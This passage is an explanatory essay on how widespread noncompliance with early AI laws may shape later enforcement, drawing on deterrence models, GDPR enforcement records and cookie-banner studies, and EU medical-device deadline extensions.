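# What widespread noncompliance with early AI rules signals about later enforcement

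## How missed deadlines can change later enforcement

The first laws on artificial intelligence include the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, and several city and state laws in the United States. The AI Act covers companies that supply general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and which other firms build into their products. It also covers companies that make or use high-risk systems, meaning AI in uses that the Act lists as dangerous to health, safety or rights, such as hiring or credit. National governments must appoint authorities to supervise these companies, and the Act relies on standards bodies to write the technical standards that tell companies how to comply. A New York City law on software that screens job applicants binds employers and employment agencies. State laws in California, New York and Illinois bind frontier developers, the companies that build the most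 capable AI models.

Many of these parties missed their first obligations. Noncompliance means failing to meet a legal duty by the date it applies, whether a company ignores the duty, meets it late or does it badly. A model provider that posts two vague sentences where the AI Act requires a public summary of its training data is noncompliant, as is one that posts nothing. But if lawmakers postpone a duty before it starts, as the EU did in 2026 with its high-risk rules, a company that was unprepared for the original date has not broken the law.

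Three things can follow when many parties miss a deadline. Lawmakers can grant an extension, formally changing the date when a duty applies or when regulators can penalise violations. The regulator can turn to selective enforcement, acting against a few violators chosen by size, harm, complaints or publicity, which is roughly what happened under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Or the rule can lose credibility, so that the companies it binds no longer expect punishment for violating it. A regulator may also leave violations unpunished for a time although the duty applies, a practice called forbearance. Forbearance can end in any of the three outcomes, and outsiders will find it hard to tell which during the first months.

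### Evidence and dilution

Mass noncompliance affects the next deadline in two ways. Everyone learns something about the regulator and the rule, and each violator is less likely to be penalized because the regulator has more violators to deal with.

If 80 of 100 companies miss a deadline, that alone doesn't show why. Complying may have cost far more than lawmakers expected, or the technical standards may have come too late for anyone to comply. In either case, an extension is a sensible correction. But the companies may have been able to comply and expected the regulator to do nothing, in which case an extension confirms their expectation. The count of violators may also be wrong. Heyes (2000), in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, a survey of research on pollution rules, points out that regulators usually record a firm as compliant by default, and cites a 1979 US General Accounting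 Office estimate that only 3% of the sources recorded as fully compliant with air pollution limits really were. Violations of some AI rules are probably easier to detect than others. Anyone can see that a company has not published a document, but a careless risk assessment looks much like a good one from outside.

Widespread noncompliance can dilute each violator's risk of being penalized even if no one infers anything from it. *Preventing crime waves* (Bond and Hagerty, 2009) treats enforcement resources as fixed in the short run because regulators cannot hire and train investigators quickly. Its example is a tax inspector who promises to audit every return with deductions above $100,000 and then receives too many such returns to audit them all.

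Bekar and Carlaw (2022), in *A Dynamic Theory of Deterrence and Compliance*, put the two effects in one model. The real chance of punishment rises with enforcement resources and falls with the number of violations, while people's estimate of that chance depends on what they have recently seen happen. In the model, violations come in waves, and high-violation years tend to follow one another. This implies that new staff will raise the real risk of punishment as soon as they can bring cases, but companies will go on expecting little enforcement until they see penalties.

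### A model of limited capacity

The economic analysis of lawbreaking starts with Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968. Becker assumed that a person commits an offence when the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would yield elsewhere. Under this assumption, a company complies with a regulatory duty if the cost of complying, c, is less than pF, where F is the fine and p is the probability that a violator pays it.

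In the simplest version p is a given number. Limited capacity makes it depend on what other companies do. Let K be the regulator's enforcement capacity, the number of cases it can carry through in a year, and let V be the number of violators. If V is no larger than K, the regulator can reach all of them. If V is larger, it picks K of them at random. So

p = min(1, K/V).

This assumes that the regulator knows who the violators are, uses its whole capacity and wins every case, all of which flatter it.

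In an invented example, the regulator can bring 10 cases a year, the fine is 15 million euros, and compliance costs 2 million.

| Violators (V) | Chance of a fine (p) | Expected fine (pF) | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | €15 million | comply |
| 10 | 100% | €15 million | comply |
| 30 | 33% | €5 million | comply |
| 75 | 13.3% | €2 million | no difference |
| 100 | 10% | €1.5 million | violate |

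Suppose the rule binds 100 companies. If all of them comply, a company that stopped would save 2 million euros but certainly pay a fine of 15 million. If all of them violate the rule, a company that started complying would spend 2 million euros to avoid an expected fine of only 1.5 million. Either situation can therefore last under the same law, fine and regulator. The tipping point is V = KF/c = 75 violators, where the expected fine, pF, equals the cost of compliance, c.

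If the rule binds only 30 companies, each has a one in three chance of a fine even when all of them violate it. The expected loss is 5 million euros, so each would rather comply. Universal violation can last only if the number of companies under the rule exceeds KF/c. That threshold matters for AI because some of the new laws bind thousands of firms and others only a handful.

The regulator with 100 companies could restore compliance by bringing fourteen cases a year, setting the fine above 20 million euros, or lowering the cost of compliance below 1.5 million euros, for example with a good template. Preventing the collapse would have taken much less enforcement capacity. When all 100 companies comply, capacity for one case a year is enough to keep them complying, because a lone violator would be certain to pay the fine.

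Nyborg and Telle (2003), in *The Role of Warnings in Regulation*, found the same asymmetry in a fuller model, where the penalty depends on how much the regulator spends on each prosecution. With 1,000 firms and a compliance cost of $20,000, a sanctions budget of just over $10,000 keeps every firm compliant, and the regulator never has to spend it. Once every firm violates, the government needs more than $10 million to bring them back into compliance. Even a government willing to raise its budget a thousandfold would need time to do so.

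Nyborg and Telle also assumed that each firm expects this year's penalty to equal last year's. Under that assumption, the industry settles into full compliance if the number of violators in the opening period is below the tipping point, and settles into full violation and stays there if the number is above it. Real companies are surely less mechanical, but a new rule has no enforcement record, so the first deadline may matter more than any later one.

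Accidental violations can also cause a collapse. In one of the paper's numerical cases, each of 1,000 firms tries to comply but has a 0.8% chance of accidentally failing, so about eight violate per period on average. If the regulator's budget puts the tipping point at ten violations, the regulator has an 18% chance of losing control in any given period and a less than 5% chance of keeping it for fifteen periods.

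### Why companies may not believe a deadline

So far the regulator has kept the date and run short of staff. Lawmakers can also move the date, and companies know this.

Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) gives the general argument. It defines a policy as consistent if, in every period, it is the best choice given what people have already done, and shows that such a policy can lead to worse results than a rule the government cannot revise. One of its examples is a flood plain where society would prefer that nobody built houses. Once houses are there, though, the best course is to protect them with dams and levees. People would not build if they expected no protection, but they foresee that the government will protect the plain once enough houses stand on it. So they build, and the army engineers then build the dams.

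An AI deadline can work the same way:

1. Lawmakers set a date and would like companies to spend the intervening time and money on getting ready.
2. Each company decides whether to spend it, guessing at what the others will do.
3. The date arrives. If two companies are unprepared, fining them is cheap and moving the date for their sake would be absurd. If most are unprepared, enforcement means years of cases, perhaps the withdrawal of useful products, and complaints to every legislator, while an extension needs only an amendment.
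4. Lawmakers take the cheaper course, and the companies that saw this at step 2 have saved their money.

This can happen even when policymakers are neither weak nor short-sighted. Kydland and Prescott stressed that their policymaker does take the future into account. But nothing makes the later policymaker consider how the expectation of leniency affected earlier preparations. The problem is familiar well beyond inflation, their original subject. Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* uses bank regulation as one of its examples.

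The capacity model can also include the chance of an extension. Let x be the probability a company assigns to lawmakers moving the date if most companies miss it. An extension cancels the fine, so the expected fine becomes (1 − x)pF. In the invented example with 30 companies, universal violation was unstable because each violator expected to lose 5 million euros. If each company thinks an extension is more than 60% likely, that expected loss drops below 2 million and universal violation becomes stable. Having few regulated companies is therefore less of a safeguard than the capacity model suggests, at least where those companies can hope to change the law. The same is true of added capacity. Doubling the regulator's capacity to 20 cases a year would normally bring 100 companies into compliance, but not if they see a one in three chance of an extension.

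An extension is also unfair to the companies that prepared on time, which have spent their 2 million euros and gained nothing over those that waited. Their situation resembles Kydland and Prescott's other everyday example, patents. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to refuse the patent, but a government that did this would soon have fewer inventions. Still, an extension is sometimes right. If companies missed the date because nobody had finished the standards they needed, insisting on it would punish them for someone else's delay. But companies that could have complied will give the same explanation.

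### When rare penalties still produce compliance

The record of older regulation suggests that a poor start is less damaging than this implies. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington drew attention to a puzzle in American pollution control. Most firms seemed to comply most of the time, even though regulators seldom fined the violators they found and the fines were small next to the cost of compliance. In a typical case that Heyes takes from Harrington's evidence, Connecticut recorded about 800 violations in an average year and imposed penalties for 21 of them, averaging $221.

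Harrington's explanation was that regulators take a firm's past compliance into account. Suppose an agency sorts firms into two groups by the result of their last inspection. It overlooks violations by firms with a clean record and imposes the maximum penalty on violators with a bad one. A firm in the bad group then has reason to comply both to avoid the penalty and to earn its way back to lenient treatment. Such firms can comply much of the time even if the agency never collects a fine and the maximum fine alone would be too low to persuade them.

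How far this carries over is open to doubt. Raymond's *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (1999) showed that the result depends heavily on assuming that all firms are identical and that the regulator knows their costs. In Cason and Gangadharan's *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (2006), laboratory participants changed their behaviour less sharply than the model predicts. The puzzle may also partly reflect how violations are counted. Nyborg and Telle's *Firms' Compliance to Environmental Regulation* (2006) found in Norwegian enforcement data that minor violations were common and enforcement against them was lax, while serious violations were less common and carried a credible threat of harsh punishment, as Becker would have expected. A scheme based on past compliance also gives regulators little basis for treating companies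 differently at a first deadline, when none has a record. Still, Harrington's finding means that a low number of fines is, by itself, weak evidence that a rule has lost credibility.

Regulators often defend early leniency on other grounds. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued that a regulator should begin with advice and persuasion, move to warnings and then penalties if a company does not respond, and keep in reserve a sanction as severe as the loss of its licence. They drew these steps as a pyramid because most cases should end near the bottom. Persuasion works there partly because both sides know that harsher sanctions can follow. Braithwaite (2018) later described the aim as minimal sufficiency, meaning just enough deterrence of the right kind, which he distinguished from minimum deterrence.

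In Nyborg and Telle's model, the regulator warns each violator and prosecutes only those that fail to correct the problem. A firm that means to comply must therefore make two mistakes in a row before it counts as a violator. In the case with 1,000 firms, this reduces the expected number of violators from eight to less than one every ten periods. Firms don't gain by waiting for a warning, because they would then have to bear the extra cost of proving that they had complied. Nyborg and Telle assumed that the regulator detects every violation, and they noted that warnings may help less where detection is the main difficulty. Warnings can help a regulator keep control, but they don't help it regain control past the tipping point, because the fine they threaten is then cheaper than compliance.

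The most useful idea for restoring compliance comes from Mark Kleiman and Beau Kilmer, who studied crime policy. In *The Dynamics of Deterrence* (2009), they argued that a regulator with too few resources should concentrate them on some offenders, because doing so, especially after a warning, takes less punishment than spreading the risk evenly. Kleiman illustrated this with a two-person game in *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy. Al and Bob can each comply at a cost of $10 or violate and risk a $15 penalty, and the enforcer can punish only one of them per round. If both violate, each has an even chance of the penalty, an expected cost of $7.50, which is less than the cost of complying, so both violate. The enforcer then announces that if both violate, Al will be punished. Al now faces a certain penalty if he violates, so he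 complies. Bob would then be the only violator and certain to be punished, so he complies too, and the enforcer doesn't have to penalize or hire anyone.

The same step works on the 100 companies without raising the regulator's capacity above ten cases a year. The regulator publishes a list of 50 companies and promises to deal with violators on it before anyone else. If all 50 violate, each has a one in five chance of a fine and an expected loss of 3 million euros, so they comply. The regulator can then use its ten cases on the other 50, who face the same odds and also comply.

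Selective enforcement comes in two kinds that look alike from outside. A regulator that pursues companies in an order they can work out in advance can bring a whole industry into compliance with ten cases a year. If it instead picks its ten cases according to whichever scandals are in the news, each company faces a 10% chance of being penalized, and may reasonably take that risk. A promise to keep to the order also suffers from the time-inconsistency problem that Kydland and Prescott described. When a company outside the order does something outrageous, the regulator will be under great pressure to abandon the order and pursue that company. Kleiman himself wrote that the hard part is making the scheme work in practice.

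Heyes and Rickman (1999), in *Regulatory dealing*, suggested that an agency may also overlook violations of one duty to get compliance with another. Suppose each of a firm's two duties costs 15 to meet and carries a maximum penalty of 10. Under strict enforcement, the firm violates both and pays 20. If the agency offers to ignore one duty in return for compliance with the other, the firm accepts because it pays only 15, and it meets one duty instead of none. But a firm that would otherwise have met both duties would meet only one under the same deal.

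### What the model leaves out

Companies also respond to fines imposed on other companies, an effect the capacity model leaves out. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, followed 217 large American pulp and paper mills from 1988 to 1996. Regulators issued only 24 fines for 423 violations, averaging $48,000 per fine. Yet one additional fine cut the violation rate across the state by about two-thirds in the following year, and the other mills responded almost as strongly as the one that paid. Shimshack and Ward detected no effect from formal orders and notices that didn't include a fine.

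This is the best reason to think that a regulator can recover from a slow start by bringing only a few cases, but the setting was favourable. The mills reported their own discharges every month, so regulators already knew about most violations, and in an average month only a little over 2% of plants were in breach. The study shows how much one fine improves compliance where most firms already comply, but not whether it would do as much in an industry where most do not.

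Companies can also reduce the regulator's capacity by contesting its decisions. Heyes cites a complaint by William Reilly, a former head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, that four in five of his decisions ended up in court. Each contested case takes up staff time that could have gone to several others, so capacity shrinks as companies' legal budgets grow. Heyes also describes models in which higher fines make matters worse because they give violators more reason to spend on lawyers.

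The model treats compliance as all or nothing, but a company can be a month late or can refuse outright. Bond and Hagerty found that this difference matters most when violation is already widespread. If every violation carries the maximum fine, a company that has decided to miss the deadline has no reason to do part of the work. They showed that some lighter penalty for moderate offences always does more good than harm when violation is widespread, though the maximum is often better when violation is uncommon.

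Finally, parties other than the regulator can penalize violations. Customers may refuse to buy from a company that ignores the law, employees and investors may object, and citizens may sue where the law lets them. Heyes notes that private suits had become a large part of the enforcement of the US Clean Water Act. In the model, these pressures add to p without drawing on K, so a rule can keep some force even when its regulator does nothing. But private suits can also undermine a regulator that, as in Harrington's scheme, offers leniency to firms with good records in exchange for later compliance. Those firms lose the benefit of leniency if private plaintiffs sue them anyway.

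## The GDPR: many violations, few large fines

People trying to predict how the EU will enforce its AI rules usually start from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its law on personal data. The comparison is useful because noncompliance with the GDPR was the norm at first. Researchers have measured compliance over time with one of its requirements, getting valid consent for tracking on websites. Nearly every site they checked fell short in 2018, and most still did in 2024. The large fines that made the law famous began three years after it took effect, and a handful of companies account for most of the total fined.

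### What the law required and who enforces it

The EU adopted the GDPR in 2016 and gave organisations two years to prepare. From 25 May 2018, anyone handling the personal data of people in the EU needed a legal basis for it, such as the person's consent. They also had to explain what they did with the data, give people a copy on request, keep the data secure and report most breaches to a regulator within 72 hours. The maximum fine is 4% of a company's annual turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher.

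National data protection authorities enforce the GDPR. They sit together on the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which issues guidance and settles disputes between them. When a company operates in several countries, the authority in the country of its European headquarters leads the case. It investigates, drafts a decision and submits it to the others for approval, according to ITPro's *Irish data regulator fails to resolve 98% of big tech GDPR cases*.

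This "one-stop shop" spares a company from dealing with thirty regulators at once. It also leaves most cases against Google, Meta, TikTok and LinkedIn to one fairly small authority, Ireland's Data Protection Commission, because all four run their European business from Ireland. For the largest online platforms, the EU later chose to have the European Commission supervise them itself instead.

### Preparations in 2018

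Website owners responded to the GDPR deadline mostly with changes that visitors could see. The EU's older ePrivacy Directive already required consent for most cookies, the small files that websites store on visitors' devices. But *Uncovering the Flop of the EU Cookie Law* (2017) found that 65% of European websites let trackers install profiling cookies without asking. The GDPR then set a stricter standard for consent.

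*We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies* (2018) found that the share of European sites with a cookie notice rose from 46.1% in January 2018 to 62.1% at the end of May, as sites rushed to meet the GDPR deadline, and then barely moved, reaching 63.2% in October. Among 104 Irish sites, the share rose from 17.3% to 87.5%. But posting a notice is the simple part of complying, and few of these early notices let visitors refuse as easily as accept, which the law requires.

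The authorities had limited means. *5 years GDPR crisis* (2023), by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, put their combined budget across Europe at about €327 million in 2022. That was about double the figure for 2016, when the EU adopted the law.

Some authorities also chose to be lenient. France's authority, the CNIL, published a recommendation on cookies in January 2020 and gave companies until March 2021, almost three years after the GDPR took effect, to follow it, even though the duty to obtain consent applied throughout.

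### From €4,800 to €1.2 billion

The earliest fines were small and local. In October 2018, about five months after the law took effect, Austria's authority fined a business €4,800 because its security camera filmed public space (The Verge, 2019).

The first large fine followed in January 2019, when France's CNIL ordered Google to pay €50 million over how it obtained consent for personalised advertising. The case began with complaints from two organisations, including noyb, a privacy group led by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems. The CNIL could act because Google's Irish office did not yet make the decisions about the data concerned.

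For two more years, GDPR fines stayed in the tens of millions of euros at most. In early 2020, Italy's authority imposed one of the larger ones, €27.8 million, on the telecom company TIM, largely over unwanted marketing calls. The Law Society of Ireland's *Google has no valid legal consent for targeted ads* (2020) mentions one person who received 155 calls in a month.

Fines grew much larger in 2021, when Luxembourg fined Amazon €746 million for its advertising practices and Ireland fined WhatsApp €225 million. Ireland then fined WhatsApp's owner, Meta, €405 million in September 2022 and €1.2 billion in May 2023. The 2023 fine, over transfers of Europeans' data to the United States, is still the record. TikTok was fined €530 million in 2025 over transfers to China, and Google was fined €403 million in September 2026 over location data.

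Annual GDPR fines have fallen from their peak. In its *GDPR fines and Data Breach Report 2024* (2024), the law firm DLA Piper counted €1.56 billion in fines in the year from late January 2022 and €1.78 billion in the next. In its *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026), the firm counted about €1.2 billion in the latest year, much the same as the year before, and €7.1 billion since 2018. Ireland imposed €4.04 billion (57%) of the total since 2018. France came second with €1.1 billion, although its figure includes some fines under other privacy laws.

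The fines are even more concentrated by company. Another law firm, CMS, keeps a public database of fines, and its *Numbers and Figures* (2026) lists 2,685 of them up to 1 March 2026, worth €6.11 billion. The ten largest total €4.2 billion, or 69% of that sum. Meta and its subsidiary WhatsApp received six of those ten, and together they account for about 45% of the value of all fines. The 2,675 fines outside the top ten average around €0.7 million each.

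The count of small fines is much less reliable. CMS puts Spain far ahead with 1,048 fines, but warns that some countries publish penalties of a few hundred euros while others publish only large ones. GRC Report's *GDPR Enforcement Tops €1.1 Billion in 2025* gives the authorities' own total for that year as 2,161 fines, 499 of them in Germany. CMS added only 440 to its database over a roughly comparable period. Regulators therefore penalise several times more companies than the public record suggests, and other companies cannot learn from unpublished fines.

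Companies have also paid very little of what they were fined. The Irish authority's fines become payable only when a court confirms them. By September 2026 the authority had imposed about €4.5 billion in fines and companies had paid barely €20 million, less than half a percent, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). Google challenged its €403 million fine in court that November, according to the newspaper's report on the challenge.

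Amazon's fine was annulled after five years of litigation. A Luxembourg court upheld it in March 2025, but Amazon won on appeal a year later. According to Reuters' *Win for Amazon as Luxembourg court scraps record $854 million privacy fine* (2026), Luxembourg's regulator, the CNPD, had not properly carried out its analysis and must reassess the case. The CNPD (2026) pointed out that the court had still endorsed most of its findings on the violations. Amazon had also complied with the order to change its practices before the hearing.

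### The home-country bottleneck

The clearest evidence on the one-stop shop comes from complaints that noyb filed on the first day the GDPR applied. France handled the Google complaint itself and fined the company €50 million after eight months. The complaints against Meta's services went to Ireland, which imposed fines totalling €395 million, but only after four and a half years. The Meta cases raised a harder legal question, but that alone does not explain such a large difference in time.

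| Case | Start | Decision | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, advertising consent (France) | complaint, May 2018 | January 2019 | €50 million |
| Meta, legal basis for advertising (Ireland) | complaints, May 2018 | January 2023 | €390 million, plus a small WhatsApp fine |
| Google, location data (Ireland) | complaints, November 2018; inquiry, February 2020 | September 2026 | €403 million |
| Tinder, access to personal data (Ireland) | inquiry, January 2020 | November 2026 | €11 million |

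The Google location case shows that a late decision may have little left to correct. BEUC's *Consumer groups across Europe file complaints against Google for breach of GDPR* (2018) announced complaints by seven consumer organisations six months after the law took effect. The decision came almost eight years later and covered Google's conduct between May 2018 and February 2020. In *Ireland's DPC fines Google 403M euros to close 2020 location data inquiry*, Duball reported that Google called the practices "historical policies" that it had revised at various points since 2019. The DPC still ordered Google to bring its processing into compliance within six months.

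Critics of the Irish authority also say it has been too soft. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties calculated that other European authorities had overruled 75% of its decisions in EU-wide cases by majority vote, and that only one other country had ever been overruled, once. That percentage is based on few cases, because authorities across Europe had issued only 28 fines in EU-level cases by then, but some of the changes were large. Ireland proposed fining WhatsApp around €50 million, then imposed €225 million after the other authorities objected. The Irish Times (2023) reported that in the Meta advertising cases, the Irish draft seemed to accept the company's legal basis and proposed up to €59 million for poor transparency. Regulators from nine countries challenged the draft, and the final total was €390 million.

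A lack of money alone doesn't explain the delays. Agence Europe's summary of the campaigners' findings, *GDPR poorly enforced against Big Tech says Irish association*, stresses that regulators' budgets had doubled. But large companies can contest every step, and a regulator that rushes may lose in court, as Luxembourg's did over the Amazon fine.

Ireland has sped up somewhat. It has had three commissioners since September 2025, after having only one for most of the GDPR's life. In *Irish privacy watchdog seeks to finalize 'legacy' cases in 2026, commissioner says*, Newman (2026) reports that one of them, Niamh Sweeney, said in April 2026 that finishing "legacy" cases was a priority. Across Europe, 572 one-stop-shop procedures led to final decisions in 2025. McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB 2025 Annual Report* notes that the authorities opened 414 cross-border cases that year, up from 350 in 2024,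 and for a second year needed no binding vote to settle a dispute. The EDPB reads this as growing consensus, but it could also mean that other authorities object less.

Lawmakers' main response is a procedural regulation that the EU adopted in late 2025 and that applies from April 2027. It gives lead authorities 15 months for an ordinary cross-border investigation, with up to 12 more in complex cases, and sets common rules for handling complaints and hearing the parties. The Google location inquiry would have run out of time in 2022 under those limits. It is unclear whether regulators will meet the deadlines, since Ireland's Google and Tinder inquiries each took more than six years.

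### How often a case ends in a fine

The most widely quoted figure comes from noyb, which calculated from the EDPB's statistics for 2018 to 2023 that on average 1.3% of cases before the authorities ended in a fine. The group published the result in January 2025 as *Only 1.3% of cases before EU DPAs result in a fine*. Decision Marketing's *Just 1.3% of GDPR investigations lead to fine* compares this with the 3.7 million speeding tickets that Spain issued in 2022, excluding the Basque Country and Catalonia.

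The figure does not measure a violator's chance of being fined. Some complaints concern no violation, and an authority can close a case with an order or a reprimand, so the rate among proven violations must be higher. But most violations never prompt a complaint, so an ordinary violator's chance of a fine is well below 1.3%. noyb also has an interest in the matter, as it files hundreds of complaints and has long criticised how slowly authorities handle them.

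The Irish Council for Civil Liberties found that 64% of the 159 enforcement measures in EU-level cases by late 2022 were reprimands, and that 83% of the cross-border complaints that reached Ireland ended in an "amicable resolution" between the company and the person complaining. Braithwaite's view of regulation is that most cases should end this way, provided that companies that don't respond face harsher sanctions. The EDPB's guidelines, however, advise against amicable resolution for repeat offences or when a case affects many people, and 87% of those Irish complaints concerned big technology companies.

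### Cookie banners as a test of compliance

Cookie consent is the best available test of what happened to ordinary violators, because anyone can inspect a website from outside. The most useful study, *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026), replayed archived copies of 11,364 websites from 30 countries to see how the sites looked at 25 dates between September 2018 and September 2024. A program looked for a cookie banner on each site and classified its buttons. The study counted a banner as noncompliant if it let people accept tracking but not reject it.

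Of the 2,479 sites that had a banner throughout, 73 (2.94%) offered both choices in 2018 and 760 (30.66%) did in 2024. Compliance rose tenfold in six years, but more than two thirds of the sites still failed. The method probably overstates compliance, because it counts a reject option on any layer of the banner, while the CNIL wants it next to the accept button, and because it failed to identify about a third of the banners that lacked one. It also failed to detect almost half of all banners, but the researchers found that these came from many suppliers, so the trend is probably sound.

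Studies that used other tests also found violations in most of what they checked:

| Study | What the researchers checked | Share in violation |
|---|---|---|
| *Uncovering the Flop of the EU Cookie Law* (2017) | European sites setting profiling cookies without consent | 65% |
| Santos and colleagues (2021) | Wording of about 400 banners | 89% |
| *Breaking the illusion* (2025) | 3,599 web forms that ask for consent | 96.8% |
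| Dimova and colleagues, 2018 | 2,479 sites, no reject option | 97% |
| Dimova and colleagues, 2024 | The same sites | 69% |

These percentages can't be combined into a single trend because the studies used different methods and standards. Santos, Rossi and colleagues (2021), in *Cookie Banners, What's the Purpose?*, read the banners of popular English-language sites by hand and judged whether the text properly explained why the site wanted to track people, a demanding standard. *Breaking the illusion* (2025) used an automated tool on forms rather than banners, and the most common fault was that people had no way to withdraw consent. Dimova and colleagues also cite work by Nouwens and colleagues on the 10,000 most popular sites in several countries, where only 15% of consent screens met minimal requirements, and a study by Bouhoula and colleagues that found at least one violation on 72.2%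 of sites. Even a proper reject button may have no effect, since many sites keep collecting data after a visitor refuses, according to *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026), a review of research on tracking.

The best evidence of what moved website owners comes from France. At the end of 2021 the CNIL penalised Google and Meta for offering no reject button beside the accept button. In March 2022, Dimova and colleagues measured a 16% rise in French sites with a reject option, and a further 22% rise by September. They saw no comparable rise after the CNIL's recommendation of 2020, or when its grace period ended in March 2021. Google redesigned its banner across the whole EU, although the decision bound it only in France. The penalties against two very large companies therefore seem to have had more effect than the guidance or the deadline. One caution is that Toubiana, a co-author of the study,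 works at the CNIL, whose decision the study credits.

Complaint campaigns had an effect too. In May 2021, before filing formal complaints, noyb wrote to the owners of 500 websites that used banner software from a company called OneTrust and threatened to file them. By August, 42% of the owners had fixed the problems, even though noyb cannot fine anyone. Its approach was close to Kleiman's advice to warn a chosen group rather than spread a small risk over everyone. The share of OneTrust banners with a reject option rose from 33% in March 2021 to 47% in December 2022. Part of that rise is due to the French decision, which came in the same period, and sites without such software improved as well.

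### How far the large fines changed conduct

On an optimistic reading, a few large fines taught other companies to comply. CMS describes enforcement as part of the authorities' daily work, and DLA Piper counted an average of 443 breach notifications a day in the latest year, up from 363. Companies that expected no consequences would be unlikely to report themselves that often, though the rise may reflect more cyberattacks. In a noyb survey of data protection professionals, 67.4% said that a fine on their own company would persuade its decision makers to comply more, according to Decision Marketing.

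Critics answer that most violators have never heard from a regulator, and the cookie figures support them. Dimova and colleagues found only 287 cookie cases in a public database of decisions from across Europe, while most of the sites in their sample were still in breach after six years. Compliance nevertheless rose slowly from almost nothing, although under the capacity model a rule with so many violators and so few cases should have collapsed. The rise probably happened because a reject button is cheap to add, even though it reduces advertising income somewhat, and because owners worried about complaints and reputation as well as fines.

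Comparing countries does not settle whether enforcement improves compliance. Across 23 of them, Dimova and colleagues found a moderate correlation between the number of cookie cases and the share of banners with a reject option (0.42) and a stronger one for countries whose authority had published guidance (0.62). But Denmark had the highest share in 2024, at 61%, and its authority had brought 15 cases without a recorded fine. Slovakia reached 43% with no recorded cases and no guidance, perhaps because its sites copied practice elsewhere, while Spain reached the same share with 74 cases. Countries that take privacy seriously may have both active regulators and more careful website owners.

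I find the critics more persuasive about ordinary websites and the optimists more persuasive about the largest companies, but even there the fines themselves may not have caused the changes. Amazon changed its practices under an order while it fought the penalty, and Google had begun revising its location settings years before its fine. Companies seem to respond to cases brought against them or against similar companies. That would explain why the French decision led many sites to change at once but still left 58% of French banners without a reject option in 2024. The paper mills that Shimshack and Ward studied responded far more strongly to a single fine, but nearly all of them were already complying.

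In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law that would relax some of these duties. Companies would have to report only breaches likely to pose a high risk to people, and would have 96 hours to do so instead of 72. Another clause, which Dimova and colleagues welcome, could let people set their cookie choices once, through a browser signal. Regulators would then depend less on how millions of banners are designed and more on a few browser makers, which they can monitor.

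## Medical devices and card payments: two ways to extend a deadline

The EU never postponed the GDPR, although most websites were breaking it from the first day. It did allow more time under two other laws of the same period. Lawmakers postponed deadlines in the rules for medical devices and diagnostic tests four times between 2020 and 2024, and some products now have until the end of 2029 to comply. Regulators agreed to wait fifteen months before enforcing a new security check for online card payments, and most payments met the requirement soon after the delay ended.

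### Why device makers depend on certifiers

In April 2017 the EU adopted the Medical Devices Regulation, which replaced directives from the early 1990s and required stronger clinical evidence. A companion regulation covers diagnostic tests, such as those for HIV or influenza. Both regulations sort products into four risk classes. The maker of a simple bandage can itself declare that the product meets the rules. The maker of a riskier product, such as a pacemaker, must hire a notified body. This is an independent certifier, usually a private company, that a national authority has approved. Without its certificate, the manufacturer cannot put the CE mark on the product or sell it in the EU.

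The new rules also applied to devices already on the market, so products that doctors had used for decades needed new certificates. The certifiers needed new approval too, which took 842 days on average, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). So manufacturers had few certifiers to apply to in the first years.

The original timetable seemed to give everyone plenty of time. The device rules were to apply from 26 May 2020, three years after they entered into force. Manufacturers with certificates under the old directives could keep selling until 26 May 2024. The rules for diagnostics were to follow in May 2022.

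### Four postponements

| Adopted | What lawmakers moved | New date | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Start of the device rules | May 2021 | Covid-19 |
| January 2022 | End of the transition for diagnostics | May 2025 to May 2027, by risk | Covid-19 |
| March 2023 | End of the transition for devices | December 2027 or December 2028, by risk | Too few certifiers, unprepared manufacturers, risk of shortages |
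| June 2024 | End of the transition for diagnostics | December 2027 to December 2029, by risk | Slow certification, risk of shortages |

The first postponement delayed the start of the rules by a year but kept May 2024 as the end of the transition, so the period in which old and new certificates could coexist shrank from four years to three.

By late 2022, the May 2024 deadline could no longer be met. By October, the 36 notified bodies had received 8,120 applications under the new rules and issued 1,990 certificates. Another 26 organisations were waiting for approval as notified bodies. About 21,400 old certificates were due to expire between January 2023 and May 2024, some 17,000 of them in the last five months. The notified bodies expected to have issued about 7,000 new certificates by May 2024, and thought they might finish the changeover by December 2027.

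National authorities first tried forbearance, agreeing in December 2022 on a common way to use their market surveillance powers so that devices with expired certificates could stay on sale while their manufacturers waited for new ones. The Commission did not think this could work for thousands of certificates at once. On 6 January 2023 it proposed Regulation 2023/607, without an impact assessment because of the urgency, and lawmakers adopted it in under ten weeks. The final text, *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (European Parliament and Council, 2023), refers to reports from healthcare professionals of an "imminent risk of shortages" and to a possible public health crisis.

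### A conditional extension

The 2023 regulation did not simply give everyone more time. It was a conditional extension, meaning that only companies that took certain steps by certain dates could benefit. To keep selling a device on an old certificate, a manufacturer had to:

- set up a quality management system that met the new rules by 26 May 2024;
- file a formal application with a notified body by the same date;
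- sign a contract with a notified body by 26 September 2024;
- keep the device in line with the old rules, without significant changes to its design or purpose.

High-risk devices, such as most implants, have until the end of 2027, and the rest until the end of 2028. Manufacturers also had to follow the new rules on monitoring products after sale and reporting problems, even for devices with old certificates. A certificate that had already expired when the regulation entered into force became valid again only if the manufacturer had signed an agreement with a notified body before the certificate expired, or if a national authority had intervened.

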